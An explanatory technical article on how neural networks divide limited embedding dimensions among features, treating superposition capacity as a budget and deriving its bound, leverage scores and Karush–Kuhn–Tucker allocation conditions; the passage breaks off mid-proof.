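# How a neural network divides limited dimensions among features: capacity allocation as a convex optimization problem

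## What it means for features to compete for dimensions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The designer fixes the length of these lists before training begins, but the input can have any number of properties worth recording in them. For example, a language model might predict the next word better if it records that the text is in French, that it mentions a dog, or that someone opened a bracket and has not closed it. When there are more such properties than entries in the list, some properties must share entries or go unrecorded. Capacity allocation refers to how training divides this limited space among the properties.

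Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute by examining their internals, call such a property a feature. The word is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards the last, that a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. A neuron here is one entry of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. They admitted that this definition of a feature is slightly circular.

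In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from Anthropic, and found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Their largest catalogue contained about 34 million features, though some 65% of them never became active over a sample of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Most features are absent most of the time, and much of what follows depends on that.

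### The embedding and the readout

The theory avoids the problem of definition by working with toy models, small networks whose inputs the researcher invents. The input x is a list of N numbers, x_1 to x_N, and each number is the strength of one feature. A linear layer maps these N numbers into D dimensions:

e = Wx = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_N w_N

W is a weight matrix with D rows and N columns, where D is the embedding dimension. Column i, written w_i, is the embedding vector of feature i. It gives the direction and distance that the layer's output moves when feature i is present. Training adjusts W, which determines the direction of every feature's embedding vector.

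To read feature i back out of e, the simplest method is to take the dot product of e with w_i:

w_i · e = n_i x_i + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (w_i · w_j) x_j)

The first term is the signal, scaled by n_i, the squared length of w_i. The sum is interference, the contribution of other features to the readout of feature i. A term in the sum is zero if w_i and w_j are orthogonal or if feature j is absent from the input.

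Features compete because a space of D dimensions has room for at most D nonzero vectors that are all perpendicular to one another. If N is larger than D, training can set some embedding vectors to zero, which loses those features, or it can let vectors overlap, which causes interference. Using overlap to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes less interference in large spaces than a drawing on paper suggests, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

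### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Elhage and colleagues named three natural choices. W = [1, 0] keeps feature 1 and discards feature 2, W = [0, 1] does the reverse, and W = [1, −1] keeps both by pointing them in opposite directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works out the errors for two features that are each either on (1) or off (0). Suppose each is on with probability p, independently of the other. Under W = [1, −1], the layer outputs e = x_1 − x_2. A decoder can then estimate feature 1 as ReLU(e) and feature 2 as ReLU(−e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both estimates are exactly right unless both features are on. In that case the features cancel, e is 0, and both estimates are 0, each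 wrong by 1. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p².

Under W = [1, 0] feature 1 is always right, and a decoder that always guesses 0 for feature 2 is wrong with probability p. For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing the dimension costs 0.0002 and dedicating it costs 0.01, fifty times as much. The two costs are equal at p = ½. (Guessing the average value of the discarded feature instead of 0 would lower the break-even point to p = ⅓, which makes no difference to the verdict on rare features.)

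A feature is sparse if it is rarely nonzero, and the example shows why sparsity favors sharing. The loss from discarding a feature is proportional to how often it occurs. The loss from sharing is proportional to how often the two features occur together, which for independent features is the product of their frequencies. If both features become ten times rarer, the loss from discarding one falls tenfold, while the loss from sharing falls a hundredfold.

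That accounting depends on the decoder's ReLU. When feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off, the dot product for feature 2 is −1, and the ReLU sets this false signal to zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, the advantage disappears. Shi and colleagues calculated that the best linear decoder for W = [1, −1] leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues explained that the loss of a linear version of their network has two parts, one that falls as feature vectors get longer and one that rises with their squared overlaps. Minimizing the sum never favors representing more features than there are dimensions.

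### Two reasons a neuron can respond to unrelated things

Interpretability researchers came to this subject by observing that some neurons are monosemantic, responding to one recognizable thing, while others are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several features.

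Polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent two features with the vectors w_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and w_2 = (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the vectors are perpendicular (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0), so each feature can be read out without interference. The features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, and rotating them back would give each its own neuron.

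Three features can share the same two dimensions if their unit vectors are spaced 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −½, which rotations preserve. If only one feature is on, a ReLU removes the negative interference and recovers the input exactly. If all three are on at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is also how an empty input is represented, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

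Only overlap between features uses up room, so the analysis of capacity deals only with overlap. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which set out this analysis, mentions rotation as another cause of polysemantic neurons but sets it aside.

Researchers dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic cases, and that what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly a neuron's function extending to related things. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron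 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

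The dispute is about large trained networks, where the features are unknown and researchers must estimate their directions. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can read every angle between them directly from W. The mathematics of sharing dimensions holds for toy models either way, but its relevance to language models depends on which side is right.

### From odd fractions to a budget

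In a toy model published in September 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones with a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

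A feature could be missing, share a dimension, or have a dimension to itself, and the changes from one state to another looked sudden. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features were made progressively sparser. The average number of dimensions per represented feature stuck at 1, and then at ½ over a wide range of sparsity, instead of falling smoothly.

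This led the researchers to devise a measure of the fraction of a dimension each feature had, which compares the feature's length with its overlaps with other features. The fractions clustered at particular values. Features in opposite pairs had ½ each, features in triangles ⅔ (three features in two dimensions), and features in pentagons ⅖. When the packing was efficient, the fractions seemed to add up to the number of dimensions.

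Elhage and colleagues explained a good deal of this through geometry. They compared the features to points that repel one another on a sphere, and the sudden changes to phase changes in physics. Later the same year, Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research (an AI safety organization) and the Flatiron Institute (a center for computational science) treated the fractions as shares of a budget. If the shares can never sum to more than D, then training divides a fixed quantity among competing uses, and economics and optimization theory have a standard account of how to do that optimally. The question is which rule of division would leave so many features at exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only some in between.

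They called a feature's share its capacity, which in this analysis always means the fraction of a dimension that one feature has to itself. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that are discussed under the same name.

### Storing a list and computing a sum

Scherlis and colleagues also changed the toy model, and the two versions are easy to confuse because both begin with e = Wx.

The Anthropic model is trained to compress N numbers into D numbers and then reconstruct all N, using the transpose of the same weight matrix followed by a ReLU. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors on every feature, weighted by importance. The two-feature example above is a small version of this task.

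In the Redwood model nothing has to be restored. The target is a single number, the weighted sum of squares

y = v_1 x_1² + v_2 x_2² + … + v_N x_N²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. With N neurons that square their inputs the task would be trivial. Each neuron would take one feature, suitably scaled, and the network would add up the results. But there are only D neurons, fewer than N, so the question becomes how well a few neurons can imitate the computation of many.

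Suppose the target is x_1² + x_2² and there is one neuron. If it receives only x_1, it outputs x_1² and misses the contribution of feature 2 every time that feature appears. If it receives x_1 + x_2, it outputs

(x_1 + x_2)² = x_1² + x_2² + 2 x_1 x_2

The first two terms match the target exactly. The last term is interference, a spurious product that Scherlis and colleagues describe as a hallucinated correlation. It is zero unless both features are present, so rare features can share a neuron while adding little to the loss in this model too, even though it has no ReLU to filter out interference.

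Elhage and colleagues had also shown that a small network can compute in superposition, using absolute values. With squares, the algebra can be done by hand. A sum of squared neurons is the squared length of e, which stays the same however the embedding is rotated, so the neuron axes don't matter and only overlap does. Sparsity enters the calculation only through the kurtosis of the features, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values.

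The squared model is convenient, but it differs from ordinary networks. A ReLU treats positive and negative interference differently, while in the squared model only the size of an overlap matters. The two models also arrange features differently, with small separate shapes common in the compression task and one large shared group in the sum of squares. Results proved for the squared model therefore need checking before anyone applies them to ordinary networks.

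The analysis itself goes in this order:

1. Measure the capacity of each feature from W, and establish that the total cannot exceed D.
2. State the rule that the cheapest division of the budget must satisfy.
3. Rewrite the loss in terms of capacity, to find out how much a little more of it is worth to each feature.
4. Solve for the shares.
5. Construct an embedding that has those shares, since a division on paper is no use if no W can produce it.
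6. Train models and compare.

In the final allocation, each feature has a capacity between 0 and 1 dimension. A feature gets none if even a small amount of capacity would lower the loss less than the same amount does elsewhere. A feature with 0.4 of a dimension gets no more because a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally if it went to any other feature with a fraction of a dimension.

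## Measuring each feature's share and the total budget

Scherlis and colleagues defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / [(w_i · w_1)² + (w_i · w_2)² + … + (w_i · w_N)²]

The numerator is n_i², the square of the signal strength in the readout of feature i. The denominator adds up the squared dot products of w_i with every embedding vector, including w_i itself. It therefore contains the numerator, plus one extra term for each feature that interferes:

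capacity = signal² / (signal² + interference²)

where "interference²" stands for the sum of the squared overlaps. This ratio can never exceed 1. It equals 1 only if w_i is perpendicular to all the other vectors, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. For a vector of length zero the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 in that case.

The formula uses only dot products, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any capacity. Multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't either. Reversing a single vector also has no effect, because the formula squares every dot product. Changing the length of a single vector changes capacities if that vector overlaps with others.

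### Capacities of simple arrangements

Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, W = [1, −1], have a dot product of −1. Its square is 1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

The vectors can have different lengths. With W = [2, −1], the squared lengths are 4 and 1 and the dot product is −2. Feature 1 has capacity 16/(16 + 4) = ⅘, and feature 2 has capacity 1/(1 + 4) = ⅕. In general, two features that share one dimension divide it in proportion to their squared lengths, so any split is possible.

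Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise dot products of −½, which square to ¼. Each vector's capacity is therefore 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

In a regular pentagon, each vector is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two. The cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of ⅖.

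| Arrangement of unit vectors | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to all others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

In every row, the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) traced this to the fact that every arrangement is a tight frame, a set of vectors spread so evenly that their squared components along any direction add up to the same total. For p unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared components along all d axes add up to p, so the total along any one direction is p/d. That total is the denominator of the capacity formula, and the numerator is 1, so each capacity is d/p.

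An average over features can hide differences between their shares. Elhage and colleagues found trained networks that represented five features in three dimensions, an average of ⅗ of a dimension per feature. Three of the features formed a triangle and had ⅔ of a dimension each. The other two formed an opposite pair, perpendicular to the triangle's plane, and had ½ each.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their measure, feature dimensionality, slightly differently. The numerator is the squared length of w_i. The denominator is the sum of the squared dot products between every embedding vector and a copy of w_i scaled to length 1. They described the numerator as the extent to which the network represents the feature, and the denominator as the number of features that share its dimension. Shi and colleagues show that multiplying both by n_i gives the formula above, so the two quantities are identical.

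The unit-length copy is easy to leave out, and omitting it can make the result badly wrong. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, printed the formula without it and concluded that a vector of about a millionth of normal length could have a dimensionality of 1 while overlapping two full-sized vectors. The correct formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² for this example, which is effectively zero.

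Bal's advice to check each vector's length as well as its capacity is still sound. A tiny vector perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, even though the network barely represents that feature. A feature can also have a low capacity when the network does represent it. When Bal trained a network to squeeze 160 very sparse features into 20 dimensions, each feature had a capacity of about 0.08, low enough for an automatic cutoff at 0.1 to count it as missing. But the average squared length was about 1.4, and the network was representing all 160. An equal split of 20 dimensions among 160 features gives only 0.125 each, so small capacities are unavoidable there.

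### Capacity as a squared correlation

"Fraction of a dimension" is a metaphor, but capacity also has a literal statistical meaning, which Scherlis and colleagues derived in an appendix. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let r_i = w_i · e be the readout of feature i along its own embedding vector, which is the signal n_i x_i plus interference. The squared correlation between x_i and r_i requires three quantities:

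- The covariance of x_i and r_i is n_i, because x_i is uncorrelated with every other term.
- The variance of r_i is the sum of all the squared coefficients, n_i² plus the squared overlaps, because the variances of uncorrelated terms add up.
- The variance of x_i is 1.

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. This equals n_i² divided by the sum of the squared dot products, which is C_i.

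A squared correlation is the fraction of the variance in one quantity that a linear prediction from another can explain. So if a feature has a capacity of 0.4, its readout explains 40% of its variance. This agrees with the earlier result for the opposite pair, where the best linear decoder left half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A given W has the same capacities whether its features are active on half of all inputs or one in a thousand. Sparsity affects the loss, and therefore which W is best.

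Features can be rescaled to meet the condition that each has variance 1. A feature that varies more than another also interferes more, and the plain formula doesn't account for this. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation and multiplying its embedding vector by the same factor leaves e unchanged and makes the interpretation as a correlation hold again.

### Why the capacities cannot add up to more than D

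In the table above, the capacities in each arrangement add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can fall short of D but never exceed it, whatever W is:

C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N ≤ rank(W) ≤ D

The rank of W is the number of dimensions its columns span. It can be less than D, for example if all the embedding vectors lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space.

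Ivanov and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that is easier to follow. It uses the D × D matrix F = WWᵀ, where the superscript T turns columns into rows. For any vector u, the number uᵀFu is the sum of the squared dot products of u with all the embedding vectors. The proof also uses F⁺, the pseudoinverse of F, which is the ordinary inverse if the embedding vectors span the whole space. If they don't, F⁺ undoes F within the subspace they span and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero.

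1. **Rewrite the capacity.** The denominator of C_i is the sum of the squared dot products of w_i with all the embedding vectors, which is w_iᵀFw_i. So C_i = n_i² / (w_iᵀFw_i).

2. **Introduce a second number for each feature.** Let ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i. This looks like the denominator of C_i, with F⁺ in place of F.

3. **Add up these numbers.** The ℓ_i are the diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀF⁺W, so their sum is its trace. The trace of a product stays the same if its first factor moves to the end, which gives the trace of F⁺WWᵀ, or F⁺F. That matrix projects every vector onto the subspace that the embedding vectors span, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the subspace. So the ℓ_i sum to exactly rank(W).

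4. **Show that C_i is never larger than ℓ_i.** Let a = F^½ w_i and b = (F⁺)^½ w_i, where the power ½ means the matrix square root. Then a · b = n_i, because the two matrices cancel on any vector in the subspace. The squared length of a is w_iᵀFw_i, and the squared length of b is ℓ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a dot product is at most the product of the squared lengths, so n_i² ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i) ℓ_i. Dividing by w_iᵀFw_i gives C_i ≤ ℓ_i.

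5. **Sum over the features.** The capacities add up to no more than the ℓ_i do, which is rank(W), and the rank cannot exceed D. Features with zero vectors contribute nothing to either sum.

The original proof works in the N-dimensional space of features instead. Scherlis and colleagues scaled each row of WᵀW to length 1, so that C_i became the square of the i-th entry in row i. These rows all lie in a subspace with at most D dimensions. The i-th entry of any unit vector in that subspace is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate axis onto the subspace, and the squared lengths of these projections add up to the subspace's dimension. The squared length of the i-th projection equals ℓ_i, so both proofs rely on the same bound, C_i ≤ ℓ_i.

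The budget holds for any N vectors in D dimensions, since neither proof uses a loss, a decoder or a distribution of inputs. It therefore applies to a network throughout training, including at initialization. It also means that the average capacity can never exceed D/N, which is 0.075 for 400 features in 30 dimensions.

Networks can still waste some of the budget. For example, a network might represent 100 features as random unit vectors in 50 dimensions. The squared dot product of two such vectors averages 1/50, so a typical denominator is about 1 + 99/50, or roughly 3. Each capacity is then about 0.34 and the total is about 34, which leaves almost a third of the 50 dimensions unused. Trained toy models come much closer to the limit.

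Any gap between C_i and ℓ_i comes from step 4. The two are equal only if a and b point in the same direction, which happens when Fw_i is a multiple of w_i. An efficient embedding, one whose capacities sum to exactly D, must satisfy this condition for every feature it represents.

### A measure that always spends the whole budget

Statisticians call ℓ_i a leverage score. In regression, it measures how strongly one data point influences the fitted line. Scherlis and colleagues proposed it in an appendix as an alternative definition of capacity. These scores always add up to the rank of W, so they account for the whole budget.

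A small example shows how the two measures differ. Put two features on the axes of a plane and a third halfway between them:

| Feature | Embedding vector | Capacity | Leverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔ | ¾ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔ | ¾ |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1/(1 + ½ + ½) = ½ | ½ |
| Total | | 1.83 | 2 |

The capacities follow from the dot products. Features 1 and 2 don't overlap, and each has a squared overlap of ½ with feature 3. The leverage scores come from the inverse of F. Since F has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, its inverse has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. ℓ_1 is the top left entry of the inverse, 0.75.

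The missing 0.17 of a dimension comes from using a suboptimal readout. The plain readout of feature 1 is the first entry of e, which equals x_1 + 0.71x_3. A better linear decoder would subtract a third of the second entry, which cancels part of the interference from feature 3 but lets in a little of feature 2. The squared correlation between this decoder's output and x_1 is 0.75, the leverage score. For feature 3, the plain readout is already the best one, so its two measures are equal.

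In general, for uncorrelated features with variance 1, C_i is the fraction of variance explained by reading along w_i, and ℓ_i is the fraction explained by the best possible linear readout. Scherlis and colleagues suspected this but wrote that they hadn't checked the math. The standard formula for linear prediction confirms it. The covariance of x_i with e is w_i and the covariance matrix of e is F, so the fraction of variance explained is w_iᵀF⁺w_i. Shi and colleagues get the same matrix when they calculate the best linear readout for all the features together. The variance interpretation also explains step 4 of the proof without algebra, since reading along w_i can't explain more variance than the best linear readout.

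The case for the leverage score is that a later layer need not read features along their own embedding vectors, because training can adjust the layer's weights to cancel interference. The leverage score also stays the same when a later invertible matrix stretches or skews the space, whereas capacity can change even though no information is lost.

The weakness of the leverage score is its behavior when vectors nearly coincide. Consider w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (1, ε), where ε is a very small number. If ε is exactly 0, both measures give each feature ½. For any other value of ε, however small, the two vectors span the plane and both leverage scores jump to 1, because a decoder could in principle amplify the tiny difference between the vectors and separate the features perfectly. In practice, the slightest noise would ruin that decoder. Capacity stays near ½ throughout. Scherlis and colleagues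 note that the leverage score is "somewhat more discontinuous" as a function of W. (Capacity has a discontinuity too, at zero: a vector perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1 until its length reaches 0.)

Capacity also suits the toy models better. The Anthropic model decodes each feature along its own vector before applying the ReLU. In the squared model, the interference part of the loss consists of squared overlaps, which the capacity formula counts. Capacities can sum to less than D, and the shortfall is the amount of space an embedding wastes. Ivanov and colleagues measure the waste for a single feature as 1 − C_i/ℓ_i, which is 1/9 for feature 1 in the table.

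Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, used the leverage score for a version of the Anthropic model with 10,000 features that occur at different frequencies. They scaled every vector to length 1 before calculating the score, so it can differ from both capacity and the ordinary leverage score. For W = [2, −1], those two measures both give ⅘ and ⅕, while the scaled version gives ½ and ½. Their analysis predicts that more frequent features occupy more dimensions and so receive less interference.

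Their algebra also gives the exact gap between the measures for unit vectors:

1/C_i = 1/ℓ_i + ℓ_i V_i

Here V_i is a weighted variance of the nonzero eigenvalues of F. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the embedding vectors along one of F's principal directions, and the weights depend on how far w_i extends in each of those directions. If the eigenvalues are equal in every direction where w_i has a nonzero component, V_i is zero and the measures agree. For feature 1 in the example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, V_1 is 2/9, and the formula gives 4/3 + 1/6 = 3/2, the reciprocal of the feature's capacity of ⅔.

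Capacity and leverage score are the same for efficient embeddings. If the capacities add up to D, the leverage scores must too, and since no capacity exceeds its leverage score, each pair must be equal. The best embedding in the squared model is efficient, so Scherlis and colleagues concluded that their results were essentially the same under either definition, though they weren't sure whether the derivatives of the loss also agreed. They left open which measure would be more useful in realistic networks. Capacity is the better default for the toy models because it matches how those models read their features, while the leverage score is useful for checking how much a different linear decoder could gain.

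### Accuracy, information and use

Both measures describe only the geometry of W. Shi and colleagues warn that capacity does not determine how accurately a decoder can reconstruct a feature, how much information the layer carries, or whether the network uses the feature.

Three ways of putting two independent, equally frequent on/off features into one dimension show how much accuracy can differ from capacity.

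- With W = [1, −1], each feature has capacity ½. Shi and colleagues calculated that a ReLU decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance if the features are on 1% of the time. If they are on 30% of the time, it explains about 57%.
- With W = [1, 1], each feature again has capacity ½. But an output of 1 could come from either feature, and no decoder of any kind can explain more than half the variance.
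- With W = [2, −1], the capacities are ⅘ and ⅕. The four possible inputs produce the outputs 0, 2, −1 and 1, which are all different, so a decoder that looks up the output in a table recovers both features perfectly.

In the last case, the feature with a fifth of a dimension can be recovered perfectly, while in the case before it, features with half a dimension cannot. The lookup works only because the features are either on or off. Capacity is a reliable guide to accuracy only for linear readouts. A nonlinear decoder can do much better or gain nothing, depending on the signs of the overlaps and the distribution of the features.

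Information measured in bits depends on precision. If an entry of e ranges from −1 to 1 and a later layer can distinguish steps of 0.01, that entry has 201 distinguishable values and can carry about 7.7 bits. Finer steps would allow more bits, and unlimited precision would remove the limit. The capacity formula doesn't include precision, so half a dimension doesn't correspond to any particular number of bits.

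Whether a network uses a feature depends on the layers that come after W. If the next layer multiplied all of e by zero, every capacity would stay the same. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing its contribution from e and checking whether the output changes.

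## The rule for dividing a fixed budget among features

Total capacity is at most D for every embedding, including useless ones. Training selects embeddings by their loss, so the next step is to find the division of the budget that minimizes the loss. Much of the answer doesn't depend on what the loss measures, and Scherlis and colleagues worked it out for a general loss before applying it to a particular model.

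### The loss as a function of the shares

The capacities alone don't determine W, because lengthening all the embedding vectors by the same factor changes W, and usually the loss, without changing the capacities. Scherlis and colleagues therefore described W by its capacities, C_1 to C_N, together with S, the other parameters needed to specify W completely.

They then minimized the loss in two stages. For each set of capacities, they took the S with the lowest loss. This leaves a function of the capacities alone, L(C_1, …, C_N), which is the best loss that any embedding with those capacities can achieve. The remaining problem is to

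minimize L(C_1, …, C_N)

subject to 0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1 for every feature, and C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N ≤ D.

Optimizing S first also removes an ambiguity in the effect of a small increase in C_1. That effect depends on how the rest of W changes at the same time, and there are many ways to hold "the rest" constant. With S optimized first, the rest of W always moves to its best setting.

The marginal loss reduction of feature i, m_i = −∂L/∂C_i, is the rate at which the loss L falls as the feature's capacity C_i increases.

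### A price for capacity

Suppose an embedding uses the whole budget, and we move a small amount of capacity ε from feature j to feature i. Giving feature i more capacity lowers the loss by about ε m_i, and giving feature j less raises it by about ε m_j. If m_i is larger than m_j, the move lowers the total loss, so the original division wasn't optimal.

The limits on capacity rule out some moves. A feature with capacity 0 has none to lose, and a feature with capacity 1 has no room for more. At the optimum, then, m_i can't exceed m_j if feature i is below 1 and feature j is above 0. This means that some number Λ separates the two groups. It is at least as large as every m_i among the features below 1, and no larger than any m_i among the features above 0. Three cases follow:

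- If C_i = 0, then m_i ≤ Λ.
- If C_i is strictly between 0 and 1, then m_i = Λ.
- If C_i = 1, then m_i ≥ Λ.

A partly represented feature is both below 1 and above 0, which is why its marginal loss reduction must equal Λ exactly.

Scherlis and colleagues reached the same conditions with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for constrained optimization. They added the term Λ(C_1 + … + C_N − D) to the loss and differentiated with respect to each C_i, which gives Λ − m_i. This derivative must be zero if C_i is strictly between 0 and 1. At C_i = 0 it must be nonnegative, because C_i can only increase, and at C_i = 1 it must be nonpositive, because C_i can only decrease. These are called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.

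Λ is the threshold for adding or removing capacity. Adding capacity to a feature is worthwhile as long as m_i is above Λ, and removing it is worthwhile once m_i is below Λ. The table applies this rule to four invented features whose marginal loss reductions fall linearly as their capacity grows.

| Feature | m_i at capacity 0 | m_i at capacity 1 | Best share if D = 2 | Best share if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
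| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Price Λ | | | 3.5 | 1.8 |

With two dimensions, feature 1 gets a whole dimension, features 2 and 3 share the other, and feature 4 gets none. Feature 2 gets 0.625 of the shared dimension and feature 3 gets 0.375, so their marginal loss reductions are equal, at 6 − 4(0.625) = 3.5 and 5 − 4(0.375) = 3.5. Feature 1's marginal loss reduction is still 6 with a whole dimension, and feature 4's is only 2 with none.

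This explains why Elhage and colleagues found so many features with a capacity of exactly 0 or exactly 1. The optimality conditions at those values are inequalities, so they can hold over a range of importances. Feature 4, for example, would stay at 0 if its importance rose by half, because its marginal benefit at zero capacity would then be 3, still below the budget's Lagrange multiplier. A feature gets a fractional capacity only if its marginal benefit curve crosses the multiplier somewhere between 0 and 1.

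The marginal value of capacity also indicates how much a wider layer would help. In the example, a third dimension lowers the loss by 2.54, which lies between the old marginal value of 3.5 and the new one of 1.8. With curves like these, the reduction always lies between the two values, because the first part of the new dimension lowers the loss at the old rate and the last part lowers it at the new rate.

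### The likeness to water-filling

Communications engineers use the same rule to divide a transmitter's power among channels with different noise levels. If channel i has noise level α_i and receives power x_i, its data rate is log(α_i + x_i) plus a constant. The marginal value of power is therefore 1/(α_i + x_i), which falls as x_i grows. The rule gives every channel in use the same marginal value, ν, so α_i + x_i equals 1/ν for each of them.

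Engineers picture this as pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i has height α_i, the water settles at the level 1/ν, and the depth of water over each channel is that channel's power. With floors at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 and one unit of water, the level is 0.75. The first two channels get 0.65 and 0.35 units of power, and the third gets none because its floor is above the water.

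Capacity differs from power in that no feature can use more than one dimension. In the water-filling picture, each part of the vessel would have a lid. D'Amico, Sanguinetti and Palomar solved a family of problems in which each variable has its own limits, in *Convex Separable Problems with Linear and Box Constraints in Signal Processing*. Their solution keeps some of the intuition of water-filling and finds the multipliers in a finite number of steps.

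### Equal marginal values can mark the worst split

The three conditions hold at every optimum, but they can also hold at points that are far from optimal. Two examples illustrate this. In each, two features share a budget of one dimension, and the total loss is the sum of their losses.

In example A, the losses for features 1 and 2 are 4(1 − C_1)² and (1 − C_2)². In example B, they are 4(1 − C_1²) and 1 − C_2². In both examples, the loss with no capacity is 4 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and the loss with a full dimension is 0 for either feature. The examples differ only in how the loss falls between no capacity and a full dimension.

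| C_1 | C_2 | Loss in example A | Loss in example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In example A, the marginal loss reductions are 8(1 − C_1) and 2(1 − C_2). Both equal 1.6 at the best split, (0.8, 0.2), where the loss is 0.8.

In example B, they are 8C_1 and 2C_2, which are equal at (0.2, 0.8). The loss there is 4.2, the highest of any split. The loss is lowest, at 1, when feature 1 gets the whole dimension.

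The split (0, 1) in example B also meets the conditions. The marginal loss reduction there is 0 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, so any Lagrange multiplier between 0 and 2 works. No small transfer of capacity improves on this split, yet its loss is four times the minimum. An optimizer that started with less than 0.2 on feature 1 and moved capacity in small steps would end up there. So if returns increase, finding the best split requires comparing the losses themselves as well as checking the marginal values.

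*Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026) divides a budget of visual tokens, the units in which a model takes in an image, between two tiers whose errors differ in seriousness. As one tier's allowance rose from 32 tokens to 128 in steps of 32, its measured error fell by 0.043, then 0.023, then 0.064. Because the last step reduced the error more than the one before it, equal marginal values would not guarantee even a local minimum. The allocation method therefore tries every feasible pair of allowances and keeps the best. As a basic check on the result, moving one step of budget from either tier to the other should not lower the total error.

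### Diminishing and increasing returns

A feature has diminishing returns if m_i falls as C_i rises, as in example A, and increasing returns if m_i rises, as in example B. The type of returns largely determines whether features share dimensions. The results are cleanest for a separable loss, which is a sum L_1(C_1) + L_2(C_2) + … + L_N(C_N) where each term depends on one feature's capacity.

With diminishing returns, each term is a convex function, one that curves upwards like a bowl. A sum of convex functions is convex, and the set of allowed divisions is convex too, because the average of any two allowed divisions is also allowed. The problem is therefore convex, so any division that meets the three conditions is optimal.

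1. Let C be a division that uses the whole budget and meets the conditions, and let C′ be any other allowed division. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so L_i(C′_i) ≥ L_i(C_i) − m_i(C′_i − C_i) for every feature.
2. The product m_i(C′_i − C_i) is at most Λ(C′_i − C_i) in all three cases. If C_i is between 0 and 1, the two are equal. If C_i = 0, the change can't be negative and m_i ≤ Λ. If C_i = 1, the change can't be positive and m_i ≥ Λ.
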